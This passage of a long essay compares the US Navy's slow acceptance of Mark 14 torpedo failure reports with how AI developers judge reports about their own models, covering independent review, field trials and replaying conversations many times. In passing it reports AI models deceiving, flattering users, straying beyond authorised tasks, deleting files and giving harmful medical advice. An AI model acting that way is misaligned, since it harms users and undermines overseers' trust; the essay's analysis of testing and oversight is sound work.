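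The centre's Loss of Control Observatory has continued the count. OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 300 incidents for July 2026, nearly double the June figure. If the method stayed the same, this rise only returned the count to about its level in the month to 12 March. Eastern Eye (2026) reports more than 1,600 incidents for 2026, most of them posted by software developers using AI at work. People who use chatbots for medical or personal advice may be less likely to recognise a failure or to post about it on X.

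Public counts can therefore show that a behaviour occurs outside the laboratory, and a sudden rise is a reason to investigate. They cannot give a failure rate or show that one company's model is safer than another's, because a popular model can generate more reports even if it fails less often.

Developers are better placed to calculate a rate because they know how many conversations take place. They can also review a random sample, within the limits of their privacy rules, instead of waiting for complaints. If reviewers found 20 cases in two million randomly chosen conversations, the developer could estimate the rate at one in 100,000. In the earlier example, that rate would mean about 1,000 cases for the one report received each day.

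## Who decides whether a report is investigated

Knowing how often a product fails is useful only if someone then orders an investigation. The Bureau decided whether to investigate the Mark 14, just as an AI developer decides whether to investigate its own model, so the people who judge a failure report have usually made the product.

Independence means that the person judging a report did not make the product. Authority means that this person can order a test or a change. Suppose a tenant finds a crack in the wall of a new block of flats. The architect can order repairs, but a mistake by the architect may have caused the crack. A neighbour who is an engineer had no part in the design, but cannot make anyone open up the wall. A city building inspector has both independence and authority.

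In the Navy, many people had one without the other:

| Who judged the torpedo | Helped to make it? | Could order a test or a change? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newport's engineers | Yes | Yes | They trusted their depth recorder over the nets |
| The physicist who visited Newport in 1939 | No | No | He criticised Newport's tests, and the Bureau's corrections fell short |
| Submarine captains | No | No | Some changed their torpedoes in secret |
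| Christie, at Fremantle | Yes, the magnetic exploder | Yes, for his own submarines | He kept the exploder in use |
| Lockwood | No | Yes, within his command | He ordered the net trials |
| King | No | Yes, throughout the Navy | He made the Bureau reopen the question of depth |

Albert Einstein may have been another independent judge without authority. According to a television documentary that Matthews quotes, the Bureau paid Einstein $25 a day as a consultant, and he realised that the contact exploder's firing pin was deforming on impact. He suggested leaving a space at the front of the warhead to cushion the blow, but the Navy did not pursue the idea. The documentary wrongly places the pin at the very front of the warhead, so its account of his advice may also be unreliable.

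An officer who had not made the torpedo could still have reasons to defend it. English first sided with the Bureau and blamed the captains for a lack of initiative, according to the same documentary, though he later took their side about the torpedo's running depth. Commanding the Bureau was a step towards higher rank, which discouraged officers from challenging its favourite submarine weapon.

People with the authority to act on reports also had to use it. King joined Lockwood in recommending a simple, reliable replacement for the Mark 6 exploder, but Pearl Harbor's submarines had to keep the magnetic part switched on until Nimitz ordered it switched off in June 1943.

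### How Newport came to have no rival

Before 1923 a private firm, the E. W. Bliss Company, designed and built many of the Navy's torpedoes. The official history on ibiblio attributes Newport's monopoly to falling demand. The Washington naval treaty of 1922 reduced the number of large warships, so the Navy needed fewer torpedoes and the Bureau closed its other factory, at Alexandria. Matthews gives more weight to New England's members of Congress, who wanted to keep jobs and influence in their region.

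Politics later helped protect the monopoly. When the Bureau planned to reopen Alexandria in the late 1930s, New England's politicians and labour leaders campaigned against it, and the Bureau came to doubt that Congress would fund the plan. It got round them by including the cost in the 1939 budget of the Naval Gun Factory, to which Alexandria had formally belonged since 1923. But the Bureau wanted Alexandria for its output, so the Navy gained a second factory but not a second group of designers who might question the first.

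Milford describes Newport as having no competition at all in these years. It had designed two earlier torpedoes, the Mark 11 and Mark 12, entirely on its own, but built only a few hundred of them, so the Navy had little experience of how Newport's own designs performed in heavy use. Outsiders would also have found its work hard to inspect. When a new plant in Illinois began building the destroyers' torpedo during the war, much of the information it needed existed only in the memories of Newport's craftsmen or in foremen's notebooks.

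Few people even at Newport understood the magnetic exploder. A selected group assembled and tested it in seclusion, and the Bureau gave the men working on the mechanism only a vague idea of the project. When submarines received the exploder in 1941, only captains and torpedo officers were allowed to know how it worked, according to the Council of American Ambassadors. The Navy soon had to tell the torpedomen as well.

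The Bureau kept the exploder secret because it feared that an enemy who knew about it would develop countermeasures or redesign ships' hulls. But Britain, Germany and Italy all had their own magnetic exploders before the United States entered the war. Blandy relaxed the secrecy because he thought the fleet's familiarity with the weapon mattered more than keeping it secret.

Other secret projects of the period were less isolated. In 1937 the Navy shared its work on radar with the Army's Signal Corps and Bell Telephone Laboratories, and a year later it brought in the Radio Corporation of America. The Bureau itself worked with three private companies on secret instruments for aiming ships' guns. The Bureau could therefore have let more engineers examine the exploder without publishing the design.

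Wartime failures and shortages eventually pushed the Bureau to look beyond Newport. In March 1942 it hired Westinghouse to develop an electric torpedo, the Mark 18, and the company delivered test models within four months. *Torpedoes and the gun club* (Hoerl, 1991) argues that the Bureau's existing structure failed to produce adequate torpedoes for the first two years of the war, so the Bureau abandoned it and moved production to civilian contractors.

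However, a new manufacturer did not automatically provide an independent check. The Bureau told Westinghouse to use the same depth mechanism and exploder as the standard steam torpedoes, and the first version of the Mark 18 also tended to run deep.

### Why Christie kept the magnetic exploder

Christie had worked on the magnetic exploder and by 1938 had risen to head the Bureau's torpedo section. In 1942 he commanded older submarines at Brisbane. They fired the Mark 10, which had a simple contact exploder, so he had little direct experience of the Mark 14 in combat. He accepted that the Mark 14 ran deep, but blamed its other failures on poor maintenance and on the captains and crews.

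Nimitz's June 1943 order to deactivate magnetic exploders did not apply to Christie, whose submarines at Fremantle belonged to a separate Southwest Pacific command. The Council of American Ambassadors calls this an oddity of the fleet's organisation. Crews had to switch their magnetic exploders on or off when they moved between the two commands' areas.

According to the official history, Christie was not satisfied with the exploder either. He said he kept it in use because he feared that if his command also switched it off, the Navy would give up on magnetic exploders for the rest of the war. Until Newport could improve the device, he relied on careful maintenance and prescribed depth settings for different kinds of ship. Before the war he had also pressed for more realistic tests than the Navy was willing to allow.

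His fear was justified. Newport had produced modified exploders by the autumn of 1943, but the crews distrusted them, and the Navy ran no more trials of the magnetic feature in service after April 1944.

Christie kept the magnetic exploder in use to protect its future, which left his crews with torpedoes that continued to explode early. He could have tested improved exploders on a few submarines and switched off the magnetic feature on the rest. A commander who had not helped design the exploder might have been more willing to accept that compromise.

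Thomas Kinkaid, who became Christie's naval superior in November 1943, finally settled the matter by ordering the exploder deactivated throughout the command. Christie complied sometime between December 1943 and the spring of 1944; accounts differ on the date. He wrote in his diary, "We are licked." He then had two officers, one of them Nimitz's son, keep working on the exploder, but their modified versions were just as unreliable.

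### Obstruction or overconfidence

Blair's *Silent Victory* concludes that men in the field found and corrected every defect despite the Bureau's stubborn opposition. According to Defense Media Network, Lockwood braced for "another bruising battle" with the Bureau over the exploder. The Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 008* calls the affair one of the worst attempts to shift blame in the Navy's history.

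The dispute over depth supports this view. The Bureau rejected Lockwood's first net trial, saying his torpedoes were badly balanced, so he corrected the balance and repeated the trial. The Bureau conceded only after King wrote to Blandy about the torpedo's defects and directed him to correct them.

The charge of obstruction is weaker for the exploder. The Bureau had ordered or recommended changes to the exploder before the end of 1942, so it was trying to correct faults even as it disputed the fleet's evidence of how common they were.

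The Bureau's official history attributes the resistance to "misplaced confidence in its own past work" and denies any petty attempt to cover up errors. The Bureau's historians had an obvious reason to prefer this explanation, but a prewar episode supports it. In 1940 an informant gave the American naval attaché in Tokyo details of Japan's Type 93 torpedo, which was faster, had a longer range and carried a larger warhead than any other known torpedo. Naval intelligence considered the source impeccable.

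Cox writes that the Bureau dismissed the report on Japan's Type 93 torpedo. Its experts did not believe that Japan could have built a more advanced torpedo than theirs, and they thought the compressed oxygen that the Type 93 used to burn its fuel was too dangerous. The torpedo later killed more than 3,100 American sailors, often aboard ships whose crews thought they were out of range. The Bureau had no failure of its own to hide in this case, so overconfidence is a better explanation than a cover-up.

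The official history also says that conflicting evidence from the fleet sometimes made the Bureau more confident. This helps explain the delay over the contact exploder, since Pearl Harbor's own figures showed hardly any failures in mid-1943. It explains less of the delay over depth, because the main evidence against the captains' reports then came from Newport's tests.

Even sincere confidence was a poor reason to refuse a cheap test. Suppose the correct depth setting would have saved a quarter of the 800 or so torpedoes that submarines had fired by June 1942, or 200, and consider an officer who was 95 percent sure at the start of the war that the torpedo ran at its set depth:

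expected saving = chance that it runs deep × torpedoes saved = 0.05 × 200 = 10

A three-shot net trial would have used up at most three torpedoes, so he should have ordered it. On these figures, he would have needed to be more than 98.5 percent sure to justify refusing. An officer whose colleagues had designed the torpedo might refuse when less sure, because a bad result would embarrass them as well as use up torpedoes. An independent judge would not have that embarrassment to consider.

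### Money, and the way experts form beliefs

Lack of money also limited testing. Between 1923 and 1934 the entire Navy's budget averaged less than $350 million a year, and torpedoes were expensive to destroy in tests. Cox believes the Mark 14 could have done great damage much sooner if the Navy had paid for realistic tests and training, and if the Bureau had dealt with the reported faults more quickly.

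The magnetic exploder had suffered less from budget cuts than other underwater weapons, yet Newport still tested it badly. Money also became easier to find before the war. Newport spent about $9.3 million in 1937, so ten live shots at $10,000 each would have cost roughly one percent of that year's spending, not counting the targets. Blandy wrote in 1943 that much of the work then under way could and should have been done years earlier, even with the meagre funds of peacetime.

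Lack of money helps explain why Newport fired so few live torpedoes before the war, but not why the Bureau disbelieved the crews who later reported failures. New England politics cannot be the whole explanation either, because the German navy had much the same torpedo faults.

In his Montana State dissertation, *Damn the torpedoes*, Gary Sims makes the more ambitious claim that the authorities' denial was inevitable and that theories of how people construct knowledge can predict it "response by response". He draws on Charles Perrow, Thomas Kuhn and David Bloor. Perrow, a sociologist, argued that complex and dangerous technologies should be expected to fail. Kuhn, a historian of science, held that scientists working within an accepted theory tend to treat contrary results first as mistakes. Bloor argued that sociologists should explain true and false beliefs by the same kinds of causes.

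The Bureau did have ideas of the kind Kuhn described. Some of its theorists believed the size of a warhead made little difference under water. Studies in 1940 seemed to support them, because 500 pounds of TNT could break two of a large warship's internal walls, and breaking a third would have taken more TNT than a torpedo could carry. The fleet wanted more powerful warheads, but the idea survived into the war, and in June 1942 Blandy was still considering a formal hearing to get rid of it.

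"Inevitable" is too strong, however. Blandy was a senior member of the same community of experts, and he opposed one of its accepted ideas. The Bureau also responded differently to different defects. It took more than seven months of war to accept the true depth error. But within weeks of the *Tinosa*'s attack in 1943, it was testing the contact exploder in parallel with Lockwood's officers, and it then endorsed their lighter firing pin. Kuhn's account allows experts to change their minds as contrary results accumulate, but to explain both the denial and its end, it must also predict when the change will come. That prediction is hard to test on a single case.

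### A defence based on later exploders

Victor Alpher, an independent researcher writing for the Naval Submarine League, concludes from the Bureau's later work that it was neither unresponsive nor bumbling. Using records declassified in 1996, he found that by October 1944 the Navy had two substantially redesigned versions of the Mark 6 exploder, which set off the warhead electrically and had no mechanical firing pin to jam.

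Alpher's father worked on torpedo exploders during the war and left notes that helped the research, which gave Alpher both useful evidence and a personal reason for sympathy. The main weakness of his defence is that it credits the Bureau for its work in 1944 under George Hussey, who succeeded Blandy after the Navy had corrected the Mark 14's main faults. That work does not explain how the Bureau behaved in 1942.

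Alpher also believes that submarines used the new magnetic exploders in combat. He relies largely on manuals, which show that the Navy had designed the exploders but not that crews fired them at ships. The official history describes two new magnetic exploders as ready for fleet trials by the end of the war, which suggests that submarines had used them little, if at all, in combat.

### The Mark 10 notice and Blandy's censure

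On 5 January 1942, less than a month after the attack on Pearl Harbor, the Bureau told the fleet that the old Mark 10 torpedo ran four feet too deep. No admiral had forced it to disclose this, so its officers were probably not determined to hide every mistake.

But the Bureau had little to lose by admitting the Mark 10's error. The Bliss Company had designed the torpedo, submarines had fired very few of them in the war, and crews could easily compensate for the error once they knew about it. The evidence also came from official tests in 1941, not from a captain's complaint.

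The Bureau treated the Mark 14, Newport's own design, differently. It already had signs of the same depth error in that torpedo but held them back until the following spring, perhaps to confirm them first. Even so, a provisional warning in January would have let crews correct for four of the ten feet of error.

Blandy also criticised his own organisation, which is hard to reconcile with a simple cover-up. In 1943, after more than a year and a half of war, he wrote to Newport that the lack of earlier testing "reflects discredit upon both the Bureau of Ordnance and the Naval Torpedo Station". He ordered that future tests be more realistic and arranged development contracts with four other research groups.

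The censure had limits. Blandy wrote that, as far as the Bureau's records showed, no one there or at Newport had questioned the untested design, although the visiting physicist had criticised Newport's tests in 1939. Blandy's order also left the Bureau and Newport to decide whether a test was realistic enough, and captains and force commanders still had no right to demand a test.

The evidence fits overconfidence better than concealment, but the Bureau trusted its own tests more than the fleet's. It resisted the fleet's measurement of a ten-foot error, even though it had accepted four-foot errors in both torpedoes when its own tests showed them. A more honest chief might not have prevented this, because an honest expert can also trust his colleagues' evidence too much. The crews needed someone outside the Bureau who could order a test early in 1942, but King did not intervene until that summer.

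### AI developers as judges of their own models

An AI developer usually trains the model, chooses most of its tests, receives the complaints and decides which ones to investigate. It has the authority to change the model and knows more about it than anyone else. Outside researchers and journalists are more independent, but they can only publish their findings or try to persuade the developer. Similarly, Shane Jones could test Copilot Designer from inside Microsoft but could not order the company to change it.

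A company can create some independence by letting staff who did not train a model decide whether it is safe to release, though they still work for the same employer as the people who trained it. These staff also need the power to block a release, which OpenAI's expert testers lacked when they had doubts about the April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

In September 2026 internal tests did stop a release. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

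OpenAI's decision is good evidence that people inside a developer can act against its immediate commercial interest, but weaker evidence about how the developer would treat an outside report. OpenAI acted on its own test results, as the Bureau had with the Mark 10, and did so before customers depended on the model. A company that withdrew a released model because of a stranger's complaint would have to trust evidence it had not produced and disrupt its customers' work. Outsiders also cannot tell how often staff raise similar concerns and fail to stop a release, because companies have little reason to publicise those cases.

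Outside reviewers found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its AI agents in 2026, and the company then extended that monitoring.

Some former employees of AI companies do not trust the companies' judgement. The Center for AI Safety reported in September 2026 that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned from Anthropic, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned by early October. Digital Market Reports quoted him as calling OpenAI's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

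These resignations show that informed people disagree about whether the developers are acting safely. Outsiders would need the underlying reports and test results to judge who is right. Employees who resign may be freer to speak, depending on their contracts and whistleblower law, but they can no longer argue against the next release from inside the company.

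## Trials in the field that settled the dispute

Lockwood could order a trial without the Bureau's permission. The trials he ran in 1942 and 1943 settled the arguments over depth and the contact exploder, which patrol reports alone had not settled.

A trial is decisive when the two sides' explanations predict different results. Suppose a cook complains that her oven burns cakes, and the maker replies that she leaves them in too long. Another burnt cake fits both explanations. A thermometer inside the oven can settle the matter, because it will read well above the setting if she is right and close to it if the maker is right.

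Another captain's report of a miss could not settle the dispute, because anyone who blamed the crews could explain it as easily as the earlier ones.

### The net at Albany

By June 1942 the Bureau had admitted that the Mark 14 ran four feet too deep, while Lockwood's captains suspected a much larger error. A torpedo set for ten feet and fired through a net should leave a hole about 14 feet down if the Bureau was right, and deeper if the captains were. Nobody had to estimate a ship's course or speed, so bad aim could not explain the result.

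According to HistoryNet, Lockwood's men got a 500-foot net from a fisherman and anchored it outside Frenchman's Bay, near Albany in Western Australia. They took a Mark 14 from the submarine *Skipjack* and replaced its warhead with an exercise head. To match the warhead's weight, they filled the exercise head with calcium chloride solution, which is denser than water. Newport had not matched the weight in many of its trials.

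On 20 June a submarine fired the torpedo from about 900 yards, and divers found the hole 25 feet down, 15 feet deeper than the setting. The next day two more torpedoes ran 8 and 11 feet too deep. Newport's check firings had covered the first 880 yards of a run, so both sides were measuring much the same part of the run.

The average error was just over 11 feet, and even the smallest was twice the Bureau's figure. But there were only three results and they varied widely, so the 95 percent confidence interval for the average runs from about 3 to 20 feet. The first three shots therefore did not quite rule out an error of four feet.

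In July the Bureau objected that Lockwood's exercise head was shorter than a warhead and had upset the torpedo's trim, its balance from nose to tail. The objection was reasonable, because a shorter head of the same weight displaces less water, which makes the nose less buoyant and could make the torpedo run deeper. It was also easy to test, because if the Bureau was right, a head of the right length should remove most of the extra depth. Lockwood's men lengthened the head, fired again and got the same result.

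Admiral Ernest King, angry at the news of the trials, put pressure on the Bureau. Commander James King, whom the Bureau brought out of retirement to lead its research and development, ran new tests. He had earlier been responsible for adding explosive to the warhead, one of the changes that made the torpedo run deep. Newport usually tested from a barge, but Commander King fired into nets from submarines, and his results matched Lockwood's. The official history on ibiblio credits the summer's net firings to an order from Admiral King, not to Lockwood.

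On 1 August, six weeks after the first shot at Albany, the Bureau told the fleet that the torpedo ran ten feet too deep. Newport had run depth trials in October 1941 and early 1942, which a documentary quoted by Matthews overlooks when it calls Albany the first controlled test of the torpedo since 1926. Albany differed from those trials because its net measured depth without relying on water pressure.

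### Setting torpedoes shallower before anyone knew why

When the Bureau sent its notice, it knew the size of the error but not the cause. Captains could correct for the error by subtracting ten feet from the depth they wanted, and Lockwood, as soon as he had his results, had told his own captains to adjust their settings. The correction was quick and free, and a captain could undo it by turning a dial. This kind of correction works if an error is fairly steady and someone has measured it.

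Even with this remedy, a torpedo that ran ten feet too deep could not strike a hull that reached less than ten feet below the surface, because a captain could not set a depth of less than zero. Many captains set zero for every shot to be safe, which Cox notes made a torpedo more likely to break the surface.

The ten-foot correction was also too large at the slower speed, where the error was smaller. A captain who used it at that speed could have made his torpedoes run about five feet too shallow. Nobody could have worked that out without knowing the cause of the error, so the Bureau still had to find it.

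OpenAI used a similar remedy in April 2025, when it restored an earlier version of GPT-4o before knowing how much each change had contributed to the model's flattery of users.

### The *Tinosa* and the stationary tanker

The submarine *Tinosa* left Midway on 7 July 1943, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Tinosa I (SS-283)*. On 24 July, guided by codebreakers, her captain, Lawrence Daspit, found the *Tonan Maru No. 3*, a former whale factory ship of about 19,000 tons that Japan was using as an oil tanker. The tanker had no escort and was not zigzagging.

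According to HistoryNet, Daspit first fired four torpedoes at nearly a right angle to the tanker's course. He saw two small splashes against the hull but no explosion. The tanker turned away, which left him a poor angle, but he fired two more. Both struck near the stern at a slant and exploded, and the ship stopped.

Daspit moved to a position about 875 yards off her side and fired one torpedo. It ran straight and hit, but did not explode. He had his crew inspect every remaining torpedo, and they found nothing wrong. He then fired eight more, one at a time, and none exploded.

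NavSource's *Tinosa (SS-283)* quotes Daspit's patrol report, which records "Hit. No apparent effect" for one torpedo after another. One torpedo struck well aft, turned right and jumped clear of the water about 100 feet from the tanker. "I find it hard to convince myself that I saw this," Daspit wrote. He fired the nine shots at the stationary ship between 10:09 and 11:31. As a destroyer approached, he kept his last torpedo for the base to examine.

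Accounts disagree about the number of duds, mainly because they treat the first four torpedoes differently:

| Account | Duds | How the figure arises |
|---|---|---|
| NavSource | 9 | Counts the single shots at the stationary ship |
| ibiblio | 10, by subtraction | Reports 12 claimed hits from 15 torpedoes; two exploded |
| Defense Media Network | 11 | Fits nine single shots and the two early splashes |
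| Matthews | 12 | Counts twelve single shots, too many for a total of 15 torpedoes |

According to a separate HistoryNet article, the sonarman heard each of the first four torpedoes strike the hull, which could raise the total to 13. Nine is the safest figure because the target was not moving and Daspit recorded each hit as it happened.

Those nine shots tested only the contact exploder, because Daspit had made sure that the magnetic exploders were off. He may have been acting on orders, but sources disagree on whether Nimitz gave the order on 24 June or on 24 July, the day of the attack. The U.S. Naval Institute also gives the June date, which fits better because the submarine sailed on 7 July and its magnetic exploders were disconnected by the time it attacked.

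### What nine duds in a row could prove

Critics could put an ordinary miss down to bad aim, but not a torpedo that the captain had watched hit a stationary ship. They could still argue that he had been unlucky. The Pearl Harbor command's figures from mid-1943, nine failures against some 600 hits, implied that about 1.5 percent of hits were duds. If each torpedo had that chance of failing, independently of the others, the probability of nine duds in a row was:

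0.015^9 ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁷

Later tests suggested that about 70 percent of square hits were duds. At that rate the probability was:

0.70^9 ≈ 0.04

Daspit's result was therefore about a thousand trillion times as likely at the higher rate. Bad luck was not a serious explanation.

A bad batch was a more plausible explanation. All nine torpedoes came from the same submarine, so the same workshop might have assembled them badly, or the same torpedomen might have made the same mistake with each. Suppose the fleet's exploders were generally sound, but one submarine in 100 sailed with a batch in which 70 percent were duds. The chance that a particular submarine had such a batch and then saw nine duds in a row would be 0.01 × 0.04, or 0.0004. If a defect in every exploder caused the same failure rate across the fleet, the chance of nine duds in a row would be 0.04, only 100 times as high. Lockwood was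 also reading reports from many submarines, so sooner or later one of them would probably have had a bad batch, and its captain's report would have attracted the most attention.

This is why the torpedo that Daspit saved was valuable. The workshop at Pearl Harbor found it in good condition. If its exploder had been badly assembled, a bad batch would have seemed the most likely cause. Soon afterwards, according to the official history on ibiblio, the *Haddock* hit a 10,500-ton tanker twice, then fired 11 more torpedoes at it in three attacks without another explosion. Some of those may have missed, but a bad batch could explain both submarines' failures only if the *Haddock* had one too.

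Daspit's attack also offered a clue to the cause. The two torpedoes that exploded had struck at a slant, and the nine that failed had struck squarely. If the angle made no difference, the chance that both explosions would come from the two slanting hits was 1 in 55. That was suggestive, but the ship had also been moving when those two torpedoes struck, so a test was needed that changed only the angle.

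### Live torpedoes against a cliff

Charles Momsen, a submarine officer at Pearl Harbor, suggested firing live torpedoes at the vertical cliffs of Kahoolawe, an uninhabited Hawaiian island, until one failed to explode. Divers could then recover the dud. Lockwood gave the job to the submarine *Muskallunge*, and the torpedoes to be fired included the *Tinosa*'s last one. Matthews dates the shots to 31 August 1943.

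The crew aimed as squarely at the rock as they could. The first two torpedoes exploded, but the third only threw up a column of water and compressed air. Divers retrieved it with its warhead still live. Technicians then took it apart, which Milford, writing for the Naval Submarine League, calls "rather risky".

One dud in three shots was only moderate evidence of a high failure rate, since even a true rate of 1.5 percent would produce at least one dud in three shots about 4 percent of the time. The recovered exploder was more informative. It had released its firing pin as intended, but the pin had struck too weakly to set off the caps, and its guides were badly bent. The bent guides pointed to the force of the collision rather than to poor storage or assembly, which a damp cap or a missing part would have suggested.

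### Dropping warheads into a dry dock

Lockwood's men next filled several warheads with cinder concrete instead of explosive and fitted them with ordinary contact exploders. According to HistoryNet, they dropped the warheads 90 feet down a wire from a crane onto steel plates in an empty dry dock. When a warhead landed squarely, the exploder failed seven times out of ten. Setting the plates at 45 degrees halved the failure rate, and at an even more glancing angle, every exploder worked.

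This trial was a decisive test of the bad-batch explanation. Badly assembled exploders should have failed about as often at any angle. Instead, failures became rarer as the blow became more glancing, as expected if the design could not withstand a square impact.

The official history gives the height of the drop as 900 feet. The speed of a falling object shows which figure is right. Ignoring air resistance, the height needed to reach a speed v is:

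h = v²/2g

The "900" is almost certainly a misprint for 90. A torpedo at 46 knots travels 77.6 feet per second, and a warhead has to fall about 94 feet to reach that speed. Dropped from 90 feet, it lands at about 45 knots. From 900 feet it would land at more than 140 knots, and no dockyard crane was that tall.

The 70 percent figure is imprecise. If "seven out of ten" refers to ten drops, the true failure rate could have been anywhere from about 35 to 93 percent. The dropped warheads also lacked the rest of the torpedo behind them, so they may have crumpled somewhat differently. The effect of impact angle mattered more than the precise rate, and it gave Lockwood another interim remedy. He immediately told his crews at sea to avoid the square shots they had trained to make. Cox writes that this reduced the number of duds.

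### A lighter firing pin

HistoryNet puts the force of the collision at about 500 times gravity, so every ounce of the moving block that carried the firing pin pressed on its guides with about 31 pounds of force. The Pearl Harbor workshops made the moving parts as light as they could by replacing steel with aluminium alloy. HistoryNet reports that the metal came from the propellers of Japanese aircraft shot down in the attack on Pearl Harbor, but NavSource traces it to the engine of one that crashed.

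The submarine *Halibut* then fired seven torpedoes with modified exploders at Kahoolawe, again as squarely as possible, and six exploded. If 70 percent had still been duds, the chance of at least six exploding would have been about 0.4 percent. But the *Muskallunge*'s unmodified torpedoes had also done better against the cliffs than the drop tests suggested. If only one in three had been duds before the change, the chance of at least six in seven exploding without any improvement would have been about 26 percent. The cliff shots alone therefore did not show that the new pin was better. The case for it also rested on the drop tests and the bent guides, which explained why a lighter pin should work.

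The Bureau was running its own trials in Chesapeake Bay at the same time. It fired torpedoes at armour plates suspended in the water and found, as Lockwood had by a different method, that a direct hit produced more friction than the pin could overcome. The two teams disagreed only about the remedy. The Bureau favoured a stronger spring to drive the pin harder, but it then accepted Pearl Harbor's lighter pin and used both. By September 1943, according to a profile of Lockwood for the Naval Submarine League, submarines were leaving on patrol with reliable torpedoes.

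In the 1930s, Newport had run tests much like the drop tests, throwing torpedoes against steel plates laid over sand, and had strengthened the spring as a result. But those tests had settled the question only for the slower torpedoes of the time.

### Replaying a conversation many times

The decisive trial for a report about an AI model is usually to replay the recorded conversation many times on the same model version. Suppose a user reports that a chatbot encouraged him to stop taking his medicine, and the developer suspects that he faked the screenshot or left out an instruction that provoked the answer. Some of the replays should produce similar advice if the record is genuine and complete, but few or none should if it is fake.

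The tester restores the conditions of the original conversation, including the model version, its standing instructions, its settings and any tools it could use. The tester then gives the model everything that came before the bad answer, including the model's own earlier replies, and has it answer again. Sending only the user's messages would be a weaker test, because the model might reply differently early on and change the rest of the conversation.

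The tester has to repeat this because a model's answers vary from run to run. For a behaviour with a 2 percent chance on each attempt, ten attempts would all look normal 82 percent of the time, since 0.98^10 ≈ 0.82. To have a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once, the tester needs:

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.98 ≈ 148

That is about 150 attempts. The number rises quickly as the behaviour becomes rarer:

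| Chance of the behaviour on each attempt | Chance that ten attempts all look normal | Attempts needed for a 95 percent chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | 0.1 percent | 5 |
| 10 percent | 35 percent | 29 |
| 2 percent | 82 percent | 149 |
| 0.1 percent | 99 percent | 2,995 |

An engineer who tries a conversation ten times and writes "could not reproduce" has therefore learned very little about a behaviour that occurs 2 percent of the time. That behaviour would still occur 20,000 times in a million similar conversations. A computer can run 150 replays unattended, but someone has to check the answers or check that an automatic grader recognises the fault.

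Replays can also test the claim that the user provoked the model. The tester removes only the suspect wording and runs the same number of replays, much as Lockwood's men changed only the angle of the plates. If 30 of 150 replays go wrong with the wording and 29 of 150 without it, the wording is not the cause. If none go wrong without it, the wording matters, though the developer must still decide whether an ordinary user might write something similar.

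### When an exact replay is impossible

The developer may not have access to the whole conversation. The user may have saved only a screenshot, the developer may have deleted its copy, or privacy rules may prevent staff from opening it. Testers can try to reconstruct what happened, but they may leave out whatever triggered the behaviour.

This makes a negative result much weaker evidence. Suppose a tester thinks a report is as likely to be true as false, then runs enough replays to have a 95 percent chance of seeing the behaviour if it is real and the trigger is present. If the replays use the exact conversation, a clean result should reduce the tester's belief in the report from 50 percent to about 5 percent. If they use a reconstruction with only a one-in-five chance of including the trigger, a clean result should reduce that belief only to about 45 percent. Users can help by saving the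 full conversation with its date and the name of the model, as Daspit saved his last torpedo.

Developers also replace their models often, and an outsider cannot replay a conversation on a version that the company no longer offers. The developer can, if it has kept the model and the instructions that went with it. A replay on the newer version can help show whether current users face the problem, but it cannot show whether the original report was true, because the update may have removed the behaviour or made it rarer.

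Even the right version of a model can behave differently if the fault lies in the system that runs it. In August 2025, a routing error at Anthropic sent some requests to the wrong servers. Replaying those requests on a correctly configured server would not have reproduced the fault, so testers also need to know which servers and software handled the original request.

Private context is harder to restore. A chatbot may have drawn on its memory of earlier conversations, a user's medical file, or confidential instructions from the company that built a product around the model. The user may be unwilling to share this material, and the developer may have no right to see it. The user or that company could run the replays and send the developer only the counts. Another option is to replace names and other private details with invented ones. Whoever does this should check that the altered conversation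 still produces the behaviour, because the change may have removed the trigger.

When testers replay an incident in which an AI agent deleted someone's files, they also have to let the agent act on a copy, so that reproducing the failure does no more damage. The copy must resemble the original in whatever way affected the agent's decision, as Lockwood's exercise head had to match the warhead in weight and length.

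## Whether the pattern holds for other weapons, for software and for AI

The Mark 14 torpedo is famous because its users were right and its maker was slow to believe them, so this one case shows little about how makers usually treat complaints. Three more cases help test whether the pattern holds: the German navy's torpedoes of 1939–1940, the US Army's M16 rifle in Vietnam, and the Therac-25, a radiation machine that overdosed patients in the 1980s. The questions for each are what users reported, how the maker answered, what the tests had missed, who forced the correction and how long it took.

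### German torpedoes, 1939–1942

German U-boats went to war in September 1939 with torpedoes that ran too deep, exploded early and sometimes failed to explode on impact. *Wolves Without Teeth* (Wright, 2010) reconstructs the affair from war diaries and court-martial records. The Torpedo Inspectorate and its testing institute at Eckernförde controlled torpedo design and testing, and had no more outside competition than Newport did.

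The first serious loss came within two weeks. On 14 September U-39 fired three torpedoes with magnetic exploders at the aircraft carrier *Ark Royal*. All three exploded early, and the carrier's escorts found the submarine and sank her, though her crew survived. Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, began asking questions the same day. The Inspectorate suspected that captains had misjudged their position and so chosen the wrong setting for the local magnetic field. Operator error was a reasonable explanation, because at least one captain had sailed without the charts he needed.

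On 2 October the navy told U-boats to use contact shots only, which made the depth error matter. The testing institute already knew about the error. Unlike Newport, it had accepted the results of its net tests, which in December 1936 showed torpedoes running about 2.5 metres, or eight feet, too deep. It introduced a new depth spring to correct this. In May 1939 another net test showed that the spring had not worked, but Oskar Wehr, the institute's head, did not tell the Inspectorate. He later said that reporting a fault without a remedy would harm morale, and that depth had seemed unimportant because everyone expected the magnetic exploder to work.

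At a meeting on 8 October, nobody who knew of the depth error mentioned it. A more junior officer, August Kattentidt, then bypassed Wehr and told the head of another department, and the news reached Dönitz on 20 October. This was seven weeks into the war, whereas American captains waited more than seven months to hear the same about their torpedoes. But nobody had needed to measure the error first, because a test had already found it almost three years earlier and the result had not been escalated.

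The tests had missed the other faults. The navy approved the contact exploder in 1928 after two shots at a suspended plate, both of which only glanced off a beam attached to it. The institute checked each magnetic exploder by firing it through a strong magnetic field, which showed that it reacted, but not whether it would react at the right distance from a ship.

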